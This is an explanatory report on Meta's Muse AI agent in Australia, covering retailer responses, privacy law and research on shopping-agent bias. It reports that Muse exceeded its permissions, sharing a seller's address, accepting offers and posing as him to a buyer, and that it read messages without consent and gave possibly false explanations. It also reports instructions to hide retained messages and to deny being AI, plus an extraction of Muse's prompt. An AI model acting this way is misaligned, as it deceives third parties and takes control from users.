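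Some large companies block agents altogether. Koh names Amazon, JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and the American rail company Amtrak, and attributes the blocking to both security concerns and commercial conflicts of interest. These motives can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a company that wants to protect its customer relationships will probably cite security too.

Australia had a similar dispute before Muse arrived. *AI Shopping Arrives in Australia, Retailers Revolt* (Braue, 2026) describes a purchase Mastercard completed in January 2026 with a Commonwealth Bank card as the country's first by an AI agent. Other companies were blocking bots at the time.

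Sellers have options between blocking agents and welcoming them. Walmart plans to let customers create separate profiles for their agents, so that it can tell an agent's purchases from the person's own. Walmart would then keep the sale and some of what it knows about the customer. Sellers could also let agents in but treat them worse than people. One eCommerceNews headline warned that car dealerships could hide prices from AI shoppers or refuse to give them quotes.

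Blocking agents makes sense mainly for retailers whose customers would come anyway. Amazon can turn agents away because people already start their shopping there. Kogan can rely on that habit much less, and an order through Muse is better for it than an order that goes to Temu. The partners also lose little by joining for now, because few Australians have had time to get used to shopping through Muse. The danger is that the partners help build that habit before they know how much they will lose by it.

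### Small businesses without a deal

Most Australian businesses have no partnership with Meta, and many of their owners are wary of AI. In the National AI Centre's survey, 43% of firms already used AI to some extent, so at most 57% had no plans to adopt it. About 65% of the firms with no such plans cited distrust or a preference for human control. The firms that gave these reasons were therefore at most about 37% of all those surveyed.

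Firms that use AI aren't necessarily ready for agents. Only 5% of the firms in the Deloitte Access Economics survey were fully enabled to benefit from AI, although far more used it. Larger retailers are also unsure about agents. Deloitte's *The Retail Report 2026* (2026) lists agentic AI as one of the industry's "wildcards", alongside live shopping and marketplaces.

However, a shop owner who distrusts AI may still end up selling to people who use it. Shopify says its merchants' products are available through Muse, and many of those merchants are small. Muse could find a candle shop's product, compare it with others and take the order through checkout, even if the owner had never chosen an AI product for the business. The survey covered firms' own adoption of AI, not how owners feel about receiving such orders.

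Dynamic Business suggests that clear product details and accurate prices will matter more for small retailers if agents compare goods on those points, though it adds that neither Meta nor its partners said this. Correct sizes, stock levels and delivery times would also help human customers, so a shop loses little by fixing them even if few orders come from Muse.

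## The privacy critics' case

Critics object to how much Muse learns about its users and about other people who never consented. Most of the published warnings about the agent come from abroad. Two weeks after the US launch, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), from the American broadcaster ABC News, reported experts' worries about privacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, accused Meta of "mass data collection" in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*.

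Australian experts appear to have said less about the agent. The Australian trade publication iTnews ran a blunt warning, *Security researcher says don't install Meta's Muse AI assistant*, but it was mainly about security. Australian academics and campaigners have criticised Meta over its use of public Facebook posts, its AI glasses and an image generator called Muse Image. Those criticisms help explain why people distrust the company, but none of them is about the agent. The case against Muse itself rests mostly on documents, especially the instructions Meta wrote for it and left where users could read them.

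### Wide access, and training unless the user objects

Many companies already hold a person's emails, payment records or health data. An agent that reads all of these can work out things that no single source would reveal. If a woman buys folic acid, puts a scan in her calendar and cancels a skiing trip, Muse could conclude that she is pregnant before she has told her family.

Meta responds that users choose which apps to connect and can disconnect them later. They do have that choice, but few people could say what ten years of their email contain. Muse may also have exceeded its limits at times. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* that Meta's internal testing had uncovered unauthorised uploads of data, and a case in which Muse accessed a child's private photos in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Companies run tests to find such faults, and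 Meta may well have fixed these before the launch, but they are still awkward for a company whose main promise is that users decide what the agent can access.

The photos also suggest that Meta's adults-only rule does little to protect children's privacy. A parent's accounts contain school letters, medical appointments and pictures of children, and Muse can read them at the parent's request. Child-safety experts are among those who have raised the alarm, according to TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*.

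Critics also object that Meta can use people's queries for training unless they opt out. People tend to leave settings alone, and someone who has never noticed a setting has hardly agreed to it. Meta could have asked each new user a yes-or-no question instead. It would presumably have collected less training data that way because, critics argue, some people who never opt out would have said no.

In Meta's favour, Australians can opt out this time. In 2024 Meta admitted using Australians' public posts and photos, some from as far back as 2007, to train its AI tools. It offered Europeans a form for objecting, but not Australians. Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences at RMIT University in Melbourne, explained in RMIT's *Facebook admits to data scraping Australian accounts, despite previous denials* that European law required this and that Australia had no similar legislation. The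 Muse opt-out is therefore an improvement, although it may depend on Meta's policy rather than on any legal right.

### What TIME found in Muse's instructions

The most important evidence so far is TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which analysed the internal instructions that Meta gives the agent. Every hour, Muse updates files on its user and on the people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The files record how the user met each person, what they have in common, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. According to Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), WIRED also described hourly updates and a "page" for each person.

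Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night. Meta wants it to infer users' goals, including goals they "have not said out loud", and to learn which prompts they respond to. One example in the instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

That example is harmless or alarming depending on what the nudge is for. A reminder to take medicine works better when the person is paying attention, but a seller would pay a good deal to know when the same person is easiest to persuade. TIME did not report that Meta uses the files to sell things, and Meta told the magazine that the data does not go to its advertising system. But Muse can make purchases itself, so the information could influence what someone buys without leaving the agent.

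Meta did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters most to its users, including "information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be helpful. That is a reasonable defence of memory in general, but a weaker defence of notes on people's alliances and quarrels, which few users can have had in mind when they connected Gmail for help with appointments.

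Meta has also been fairly open about how this works, so it probably has nothing to hide. Users can browse the files and export a copy, and David Singleton, the Muse engineering chief, has encouraged them to "explore the internals of the system". However, TIME doubted that most users know the files exist, and those who do not cannot object to what the files contain.

The instructions also complicate Meta's statement that each user's virtual machine is isolated. They include the line "Muse agents across many VMs teach each other through shared lessons". The agents are supposed to remove names and other identifying details first. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the whole product and does not pass them directly from one machine to another. The removal requirement partly fills a gap in the launch post, which did not commit Meta to removing identifying details before training.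 But Meta relies on the agent to remove them, and language models miss things. Some lessons might also identify a person through their subject matter, such as one drawn from the troubles of the only baker in a small town.

Meta's instructions about forgetting are harder to defend. Its spokesperson repeated that users can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things. However, the message where the user first mentioned the subject can stay in the chat, and Meta instructs Muse, "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". Somebody who asks an assistant to forget a diagnosis would surely want to know that it is still in the chat, though Meta may have thought that the warning would confuse people or that anyone could see the message by scrolling up.

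TIME found that Meta also tries to make Muse seem like a companion. Its instructions include the lines "You are not a chatbot" and "You are becoming someone." For voice mode, Meta tells Muse never to call itself "AI" and to avoid mentioning that it lacks emotions. This matters for privacy because people confide in friends more readily than in software, and Muse keeps notes on what they confide.

### People who never signed up

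Users can read their files and change their settings, but their friends, relatives and colleagues cannot, even though several people's agents may hold pages about them. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that the 3.9 billion people who use Meta's apps could add to Muse's stored information about their friends, family and contacts.

That number is a loose upper limit, since Muse has had only a few million weekly users and each agent learns about the people its own user deals with. But if 4 million users had 50 contacts each, their agents could still keep up to 200 million pages, although many would describe the same people.

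Meta's reply depends on the user choosing to share the information, but that choice doesn't protect the friend it concerns. For example, Meta advertised Muse's ability to remember friends' dietary restrictions. In a sense this is trivial, because nobody thinks a host needs permission to remember that a guest can't eat nuts, and a human secretary would write it down.

The critics have the better of this argument, I think most readers would agree, once the notes go beyond nuts.

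Unlike a host who remembers a guest's quarrels, Muse keeps notes about them on the servers of Meta, which may also run the guest's Instagram account, and revises those notes every hour. The guest has no way to find out what the notes contain.

The same problem will become more visible when Muse reaches Meta's AI glasses in Australia. In Macquarie University's *Meta is flooding the market with Kylie Jenner's AI glasses*, a cybersecurity expert who wants the glasses banned argued that "no one walking past is meaningfully consenting" to being filmed. He was talking about the glasses, not Muse, but a bystander is in much the same position as someone whose email is read by a friend's agent.

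### When people do some of the agent's work

iTnews reported that Meta was testing a "human concierge" for Muse, though users may assume that only software handles what they give the agent. The commentator Paul Walsh goes further in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (2026), alleging that Meta employed human contractors without disclosing it. He is strongly hostile to the product and his allegation is unconfirmed, so it should carry less weight than the instructions TIME read.

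Even an openly advertised human concierge would be hard to reconcile with Meta's policy against accessing users' Muse data. A person who calls a clinic to move an appointment has to know whose appointment it is, and may learn what it is for. Meta could address this by asking users before it passes a task to a person and showing them what that person will see.

Critics have reason to ask about privacy, because Meta's contractors have seen private material before. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors had come across personal information that people shared with Meta's chatbots. It also recalled that in 2019 Facebook paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats, and that the contractors did not know how the company had obtained the recordings. Facebook said at the time that those users had opted in to transcription and that it had paused the practice.

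### Why Meta's record counts against it

Much of Meta's case depends on promises that outsiders cannot check, which makes the company's record more important. The most recent example is Muse Image, which is separate from the Muse agent and launched on 7 July 2026. Anyone could type in the username of a public Instagram account and generate new pictures of its owner, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. A reporter at the technology site CNET took less than a minute to generate a picture of a colleague as a pirate, and the colleague did not know until the reporter told her.

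Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, condemned the feature for including public profiles by default and hiding the opt-out "behind layers of counter-intuitive account settings". It compared the design to a roach motel, a cockroach trap that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Allegra Spender, an independent federal MP, also criticised the feature, and Information Age reported calls for Australia's privacy regulator to investigate. Meta withdrew the feature the same month.

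The episode partly supports both sides. Meta responded quickly to criticism, but it had again included people by default and left them to find the setting, and the training default in Muse works the same way. The comparison is limited because Muse Image let strangers use a person's face, whereas Meta says the agent keeps its files from other users.

Meta also settled a major privacy lawsuit in the United States a few weeks before it launched Muse. Chen gives the amount as a "reported $18 billion", but published figures conflict, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. An older, better-established penalty is the $5 billion fine the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. In December 2024 Meta agreed to a A$50 million payment program to settle a case the Australian Information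 Commissioner brought over the same scandal.

Meta says that it has changed since then. Michel Protti, its chief privacy and compliance officer for product, says the company realised in the summer of 2019 that it needed "an order of magnitude greater investment in privacy". Meta has since built a large compliance operation, and it designed the Muse Secure VM with more care than Facebook took with outside developers in the 2010s. But Muse Image came seven years later, and whatever reviews it went through did not stop Meta from releasing a feature that it had to withdraw within weeks.

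### How the Privacy Act treats a friend's email

Australia's Privacy Act applies mainly to organisations. Its 13 principles cover how they collect, use, disclose and protect personal information, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Act. An invented example shows how the rules might apply to Muse. Priya, the Melbourne user who booked a restaurant earlier, has a friend called Tom, who does not use Muse. Tom emails her that he has left his job because of depression. Her agent reads the email and adds the news to its page on him.

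Priya has probably not breached the Act, because it does not cover individuals who handle information for personal or household purposes. Any complaint by Tom would have to be against Meta. The company is based overseas but carries on business in Australia, which is generally enough to bring a company under the Act.

Meta could argue that the page belongs to Priya and that it only supplies the computer. This argument would work better in Europe, where the law separates companies that decide how to use data from those that process it on someone else's behalf. The Australian Act makes no such distinction. Its test is whether an organisation has possession or control of a record, and Meta runs the servers and can technically open the machine. Meta also instructed Muse to keep the pages.

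If Meta does collect Tom's information, it usually needs his consent to record his depression, because health information is "sensitive information" under the Act. Tom has not consented, and Priya ordinarily cannot consent for him. Religious beliefs are sensitive as well, so even a note that a friend keeps kosher could qualify. Meta might reply that it never asked for Tom's email, but Muse also writes a page about him, and 2024 OAIC guidance on AI treats personal information that a system infers or generates as information the organisation has collected.

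The Act also requires organisations to take reasonable steps to tell people when they collect information about them. Meta could hardly write to everyone mentioned in Priya's inbox, and doing so would reveal that she uses Muse. A regulator might accept that very few steps are reasonable here. That would be sensible in a single case, but it would leave millions of people without notice.

Training raises a separate question. An organisation that collects information for one purpose generally needs consent to use it for another, unless it can show that the person would reasonably expect the new use and that the two purposes are related. For sensitive information, they must be directly related. Improving Meta's models is a different purpose from helping Priya keep up with her friends. Priya's failure to change a setting is weak evidence of consent, and Tom never saw the setting. Meta's best answer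 is that it removes identifying details, because the Act doesn't cover properly de-identified information. That defence depends largely on how well Muse removes those details.

The rules on sending data overseas may help less than people expect. Before an organisation discloses personal information to an overseas recipient, it must normally take reasonable steps to ensure the recipient follows the Australian Privacy Principles, and it can be liable if the recipient doesn't. But a company that collects information directly and keeps it on its own foreign servers may not have disclosed it to anyone. The rule would matter more if Meta passed Tom's details to a separate contractor abroad.

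Tom can also ask Meta what information it holds about him. To answer, Meta would have to search Priya's machine, which its policy forbids. It could also refuse if giving Tom access would unreasonably affect her privacy. The policy that protects Priya from Meta would make it harder for Tom to find out what her agent has written.

Australian businesses have their own obligations under the Privacy Act. Most firms with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt, but private health providers are covered whatever their size. A physiotherapist who connected the clinic's Gmail to Muse would be giving Meta access to patients' information, and could be in breach of the Act even if Meta had done nothing wrong.

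### Suing, and the rule on automated decisions

Since 10 June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue individuals or companies for a serious invasion of privacy, without proving that they lost money. They can sue over intrusion into their private lives or misuse of information about them. They must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the invasion must have been intentional or reckless. The court also weighs the claim against other public interests, such as free expression.

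Tom would probably struggle to win this kind of claim. He could reasonably expect privacy, and Meta intended Muse to keep pages on people, but a court might not consider the invasion serious if only Priya could read the page. The harm would be much greater if Muse accidentally sent his news to their whole group of friends. Tom would then have to show that someone had known of the risk and unreasonably taken it, because carelessness alone is not enough. Meta's internal test results could be important evidence in such a case.

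From 10 December 2026, organisations will also have to explain in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make decisions, or that do something substantially and directly related to making them. The rule covers only decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. That would exclude Muse's choice of restaurant but might include screening rental listings or cancelling an insurance policy, though Meta could argue that the user made the decision. Even where the rule applies, it requires only a general description in a policy that few people read, and it doesn't give anyone a right to have a particular decision explained.

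In 2023 the government agreed in principle that the Act should require organisations to handle personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable", whether or not the person has consented. Parliament left this requirement out of its 2024 amendments, which created the right to sue and the rule on automated decisions. Such a test would suit Tom's case well, because the outcome would depend on whether the page on him was fair, rather than on consent he was never in a position to give. Meta has warned that Australian privacy reform could depart from international norms and discourage investment in AI. The warning is not very persuasive for Muse, which Meta has also launched in the UK, where people have stronger rights to object.

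No regulator appears to have ruled on the agent yet. The OAIC does not seem to have commented on it publicly, and the calls in July for an investigation were about Muse Image. TechRadar based its headline, *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*, on the UK regulator's position. That is a principle rather than a finding, and Meta would say it has already followed it.

### What would settle the dispute

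Independent auditors with access to Meta's systems could resolve several of the factual questions, including whether conversations stay out of the advertising systems, whether opting out of training works, how often identifying details survive in the shared lessons, and when contractors see users' data. Meta would not have to volunteer, because the OAIC can open an investigation on its own initiative and require a company to produce documents.

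Researchers could partly test what Muse records and forgets without Meta's help. They could set up a Muse account with invented contacts, send it emails containing made-up secrets and export the files to see what Muse had recorded. They could then tell it to forget one of the secrets and export the files again. This would be cheap and would give better evidence of whether the "forget" command works than a spokesperson's statement, but it could not detect any copies Meta kept elsewhere.

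A working Confidential VM would do more for users. If Priya alone held the key, Meta could not read her files, and Meta's claim that the information was hers would be much stronger in law. Auditors would still have to check what left the machine as a lesson or for training.

Encryption would not satisfy people who object to Muse keeping these pages at all, because Muse would still write about Tom, and neither he nor Meta could see what it wrote. Meta could address that objection more directly by having Muse record facts about other people only when its user asks it to. Priya's agent would still remember the nut allergy, but it would not record her friend's depression unless she asked it to.

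## Does a shopping agent pick the best offer?

Kogan's Karl Winther says agents compare products on "specs, features and price, not hype". Researchers can test this by showing an agent the same products many times and changing one thing at a time, such as the price or the position on the page. If the agent's choice shifts when nothing that matters to the buyer has changed, something other than specs, features and price is affecting it.

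The experiments so far suggest that Winther is about half right, because agents respond to price and quality but also to where a product appears, who sells it and how the seller describes it. None of these experiments included Muse or its model, Muse Spark, and nobody appears to have published a controlled test of either.

### A mock store with eight products

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store and had the AI models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shop in it. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers took the listings from Amazon, shuffled their positions and randomly altered prices, ratings, review counts and labels, making 500 versions for each of eight product types.

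Some of the results support Winther. All three models favoured products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, and they were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. A "Sponsored" label also cut a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model.

The models were worse at spotting small differences. When the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%.

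Position had a much larger effect. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased shopper would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The researchers' statistical model estimates that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the second place in the top row about 27% of the time. The model gives each position a score, and the chance of selection is proportional to *e* raised to that score. The bottom right corner scores 0, while the second place in the top row scores 1.781 (1.224 for the row plus 0.557 for the column), which makes it about 5.9 times as likely to be chosen.

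A buyer loses nothing if the products are identical, but may overpay when position outweighs price. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price and still sell as often. With Gemini, the same move offset a price increase of only about 17%. An "Overall Pick" label, which the store awards, also raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Claude and 42.6% with Gemini.

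Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the store's label, so people who care most about price should probably tell the agent. The position bias persisted when the agents received a ranked list of product data instead of a web page, which matters for Muse because a connector can supply data in much the same form.

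The researchers also had a second AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. In three quarters of cases, the new description made no significant difference. But one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points, though the product, its price and its rating hadn't changed.

### What a sales slogan is worth

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures the effect of sales talk on shopping agents. The researchers, from Adelaide University and Melbourne Business School, showed agents two closely matched headphones or coffee machines and added one sentence of sales talk to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase measures how much the sentence was worth to the seller.

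With each of six of the sentences, the agents chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the sentences' value in money ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. With the strongest of them, a seller could charge about $243 for $200 headphones and still win half the sales.

Some slogans contain information. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is a reason for confidence if true, although the agents in the test could not check it. But the researchers also compared "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which state the same fact, and the first earned one of the largest premiums. Most of the models in this study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so current agents may be less swayed by slogans.

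### When the seller has an agent too

Mark Zuckerberg expects shopping agents to deal with businesses' agents. According to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, he told investors in October that if Muse's users want to buy something, "it's not just navigating to that business' website ..."

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for invented customers negotiated with agents for invented businesses, including Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search system worked perfectly, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, and responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. An agent that takes the first offer makes no use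 of what should be its main strength as a shopper, the ability to keep comparing offers long after a person would tire of it.

### Whether newer models choose better

The best recent evidence is *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on real web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and two versions of Llama 4, an earlier Meta model. The paper compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same place in the results, so the main remaining difference was the website selling them.

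Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. To measure the effect, the researchers paired items so that one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When an agent chose only one item, the median rate of choosing the worse one was 68% if it came from a site the model favoured and the better one came from a site it avoided. With the sites reversed, the rate was 2%.

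This preference may be reasonable, since a familiar retailer may deliver faster or handle returns better, and the study matched items only on what the user had asked for. But putting a favoured site's name on an unchanged item alone raised its chances of being chosen, and a shopper who asked for a waterproof jacket would not want one that isn't waterproof just because Walmart sells it.

Song and colleagues weakened the preference by filling in missing product information or by warning the agent against its preconceptions. The first remedy supports the partners' argument for supplying Muse with good data. It also means a shop without a connector could lose sales because its listings have gaps, even if its product is better.

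Newer models are not clearly less biased overall. The newer models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost always stuck to a budget, colour or brand when told to, while older models sometimes failed to. But Song and colleagues found stronger preferences for particular websites in the newer models of the Llama and Qwen families. An update can also change a bias without removing it. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

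### The shopping rules inside Muse

The closest evidence on Muse is a file of shopping instructions that Profound says it extracted from the agent on 25 September. Profound sells marketing software that tracks how agents treat brands, and it cautions that Meta may have changed the file since. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes the file's contents.

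Muse's first instruction is to save the shopper money. It must then discard products that don't match the request, don't look high quality or fall outside the normal price range, including unusually cheap ones. Meta calls it "imperative" that the top five products come from well-known merchants or websites. By default, Muse also favours brands that sell directly over resellers.

Most of these rules are sensible, since an unusually low price can be a sign of a fake and a well-known shop is less likely to take the money and not deliver. But they are hard to reconcile with Winther's claim, because a shop's fame is neither a spec nor a price. They could also hurt Kogan, which sells many other companies' brands and competes on low prices. Kogan is famous in Australia, but it is unclear whether Muse treats it as well known.

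Profound also ran 50 shopping requests through one Muse account. On a typical request, Meta's product catalogue returned about 60 products from 30 merchants, while Muse's browser visited three websites and found four products. Muse usually showed the user six products, four from the browser and two from the catalogue. These figures are only a rough guide because the sample was small and covered one retail category.

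The best reply to the critics is that human shoppers are biased as well. They too tend to choose products near the top of a page and those with a store's endorsement. The decoy effect, in which a plainly inferior option makes a similar product look better, occurs in both people and language models, according to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026). Hardly anyone looks at 60 products before buying a stapler, so an agent that does could find a better offer than its user would, even with its biases.

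That is a good argument for using an agent, but the agent may still be unfair to sellers. Human shoppers have different habits, so a shop that one person overlooks may appeal to another. If millions of people use the same model, they will all miss the shops it overlooks. In the mock store, the agents never chose some of the stapler brands.

### Fees, partners and the sellers Muse can reach

Muse carried no advertising at launch, but Zuckerberg said on 21 October that Meta would charge businesses a fee when the agent helps complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Sunny K S reported that Zuckerberg also said Meta would start making money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with new products, partly because of the computing costs.

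How the fee could affect Muse's choices depends on which sellers pay it and how much. If every seller paid the same percentage, Meta would earn more when people bought more expensive things, but would have no direct reason to favour one shop over another at the same price. If only some sellers paid, Meta would have a reason to favour them. Meta had not published the size of the fee at the start of October, according to Rijo's *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram ads, MBI argues* (2026). It is also unclear whether the nine Australian partners will pay it.

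In its launch post, Meta did not explain how Muse ranks sellers or whether partners get any preference. In Profound's small study, Muse took most of its final suggestions from the open web and not from Meta's own catalogue, which is some evidence in Meta's favour. But the study was done before Zuckerberg set out the fee to investors and before Muse had any Australian partners.

ShopBack adds a second layer of commissions. Suppose a kettle costs $80 at a shop that offers 5% cashback through ShopBack, and $74 at a shop that offers none. The first offer comes to $76 after cashback, so the second is the better buy. An agent that looked for cashback first could easily miss the cheaper offer, and ShopBack would earn a commission on the more expensive one. Muse might well compare the offers correctly, but the user would have to see both prices to know.

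Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon* that Muse can reach sellers that have no partnership with Meta, including all Shopify stores but not Amazon. When Muse looks for other shops through its browser, the instruction file limits it to three merchant sites per request by default. Neely (2026) notes in *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery* that reporting on the file does not explain how Muse picks those three, and that a shop left out never finds out.

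Retailers can also influence what an agent picks. Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them, according to Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*. A partner like Kogan could presumably do the same through its connector, such as by listing the products with the highest margins first. The agents in the mock store strongly favoured the top of a list, so this could affect sales even if Meta were neutral.

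Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, has already won a case about commissions and rankings. Trivago, a hotel comparison website, advertised that it helped people find the cheapest rooms. In 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers, because its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid it per click. In about two thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest. The court later ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million.

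The law on misleading conduct that applied in the Trivago case would also cover what Meta tells Australians about Muse, although that case didn't involve an AI agent. Under that law, Meta could charge sellers commissions and even let the fees affect the ranking, provided it didn't give shoppers a false impression. In 2022 the ACCC also recommended mandatory codes for the largest digital platforms, partly to stop them from unfairly favouring their own services.

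### What would settle it

Researchers could run much of this test on Muse now. They would give it several hundred shopping requests from fresh accounts and record every suggestion. For each suggestion, they would look for the cheapest equivalent product from a reliable seller, counting delivery and cashback. The price difference is what the user overpays, which matters more to shoppers than whether the agent tends to pick from the top row. Giving human shoppers the same requests would show whether Muse does better or worse than they do.

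Researchers could also use the staged Australian rollout to test whether Muse favours partners. They could ask it for the same hundred stationery items before and after Officeworks' features arrive, and track prices at Officeworks and its competitors. If Muse started choosing Officeworks much more often while prices did not change, the connector would be the likely reason. That would not prove favouritism, because the connector might, for example, give Muse better stock information.

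Only Meta could properly separate the two explanations, by showing Muse identical offers and swapping which seller carries the partner's name and which pays a fee. Allouah and colleagues propose that developers publish such results for each model, including how strongly it responds to position, price and labels. Meta would need to repeat the test after every major update, because updates can change what the agent buys.

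To help shoppers judge Muse's suggestions, Meta could list the shops Muse checked beside each one and state whether the seller pays Meta for the sale. It could also publish its ranking rules, so people would not have to rely on a file that a marketing company extracted.

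## Do approval requests keep the user in control?

If Muse picks a poor offer, the shopper can still refuse to buy it. Meta says each person "stays in control of their Muse" and that the agent waits for approval before every purchase and before sensitive steps such as sending an email. Critics say permission doesn't guarantee control, because people can grant it once and forget what it covers, or tap "allow" without reading. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave in unexpected ways once they have access to someone's data. Two people with large audiences say this happened to them within weeks of the American launch.

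### The keyboard sale in Toronto

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, wanted to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. In late September, days after Muse launched in Canada, he let the agent handle the listing as an experiment.

A buyer named Usman asked on a Saturday whether the keyboard was still available. Muse immediately said yes, agreed a price and sent him Robb's address, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Usman went to the apartment building that evening with his wife and daughter.

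*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times of the visit from a screenshot Robb posted. Usman arrived around 9.15pm and sent several messages. At 9.27 Muse answered "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available and knew nothing about the visit. Usman left at 9.38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse later apologised in Robb's name, saying he had "got tied up". Usman thought he was talking to Robb the whole time.

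Robb found out late that night, when Muse told him. During setup, he had given it his building's address as the pickup location and allowed it to reply to Marketplace messages. For the replies, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time", he wrote, "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers later down the line".

| What Muse did | Had Robb authorised it? |
|---|---|
| Answered Marketplace messages without asking each time | Yes, by choosing "Allow Always" |
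| Gave buyers his address | He says no, but the permission covered a reply template that contained it |
| Accepted a low offer | He expected a separate request |
| Arranged a pickup | He expected a separate request |
| Told the buyer he was home | No |
| Suggested he would take $100 less than his minimum for another item | No, and Meta acknowledged the error |

David Singleton, Muse's engineering chief, first said that in similar cases Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". After reviewing this case, he said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb said Meta intends to make the permission request clearer.

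Meta has a point about the address. If Robb had asked a flatmate to handle the sale and said the pickup was at his building, he would have expected the flatmate to tell anyone who agreed to buy. But a flatmate would also have checked that Robb would be home. Meta's finding means that Sentinel allowed only what it was supposed to. Robb objects that one tap covered both answering "is this still available?" and inviting a stranger to his building.

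Muse's own explanation was harsher than Meta's. It told Robb that it had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" and added, "I never asked for consent." These statements are weak evidence, because a language model can generate a plausible confession or excuse regardless of what happened. Meta can check the logs, so its account of the permissions deserves more weight.

Robb's later test is harder for Meta to explain. He told Muse to stop giving out his address and then had friends pose as buyers. "And it literally gave my address out to five people," he said. The test was informal, but it suggests that a user can't reliably withdraw a permission by telling the agent to stop. His instruction presumably went to the language model but didn't change the standing permission, so Sentinel still allowed the replies. People who talk to Muse all day will expect it to obey such an instruction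 and may not think to look for a setting.

Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps but would consider using it again, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). An approval request protects only the person who receives it. Usman, the buyer who drove across town with his family, received none and had no way of knowing that he was dealing with software.

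### The columnist's private messages

The second case is less clear. Jason Aten, a columnist for the American business magazine Inc., was discussing new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. Muse also flagged a message from his editor about a column due on Monday. Aten said he had never let Muse read his messages and remembered choosing not to, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

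In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Reece (2026) says he thinks Muse made up its first explanation, which was that it had read the notifications on his Mac.

Meta denies that Muse read anything without permission. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said the feature is "entirely opt-in" and requires both Apple's Full Disk Access setting, which lets an app read almost everything on a Mac, and Muse's own connector for Messages. According to *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Singleton added that the Messages options stay greyed out until the user grants Full Disk Access, and that the app then restarts. A user would find it hard to turn the feature on by accident.

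Aten maintains that Full Disk Access was off at the time. Heer (2026) reports in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that Aten also says he declined the Messages connector and later found it switched on.

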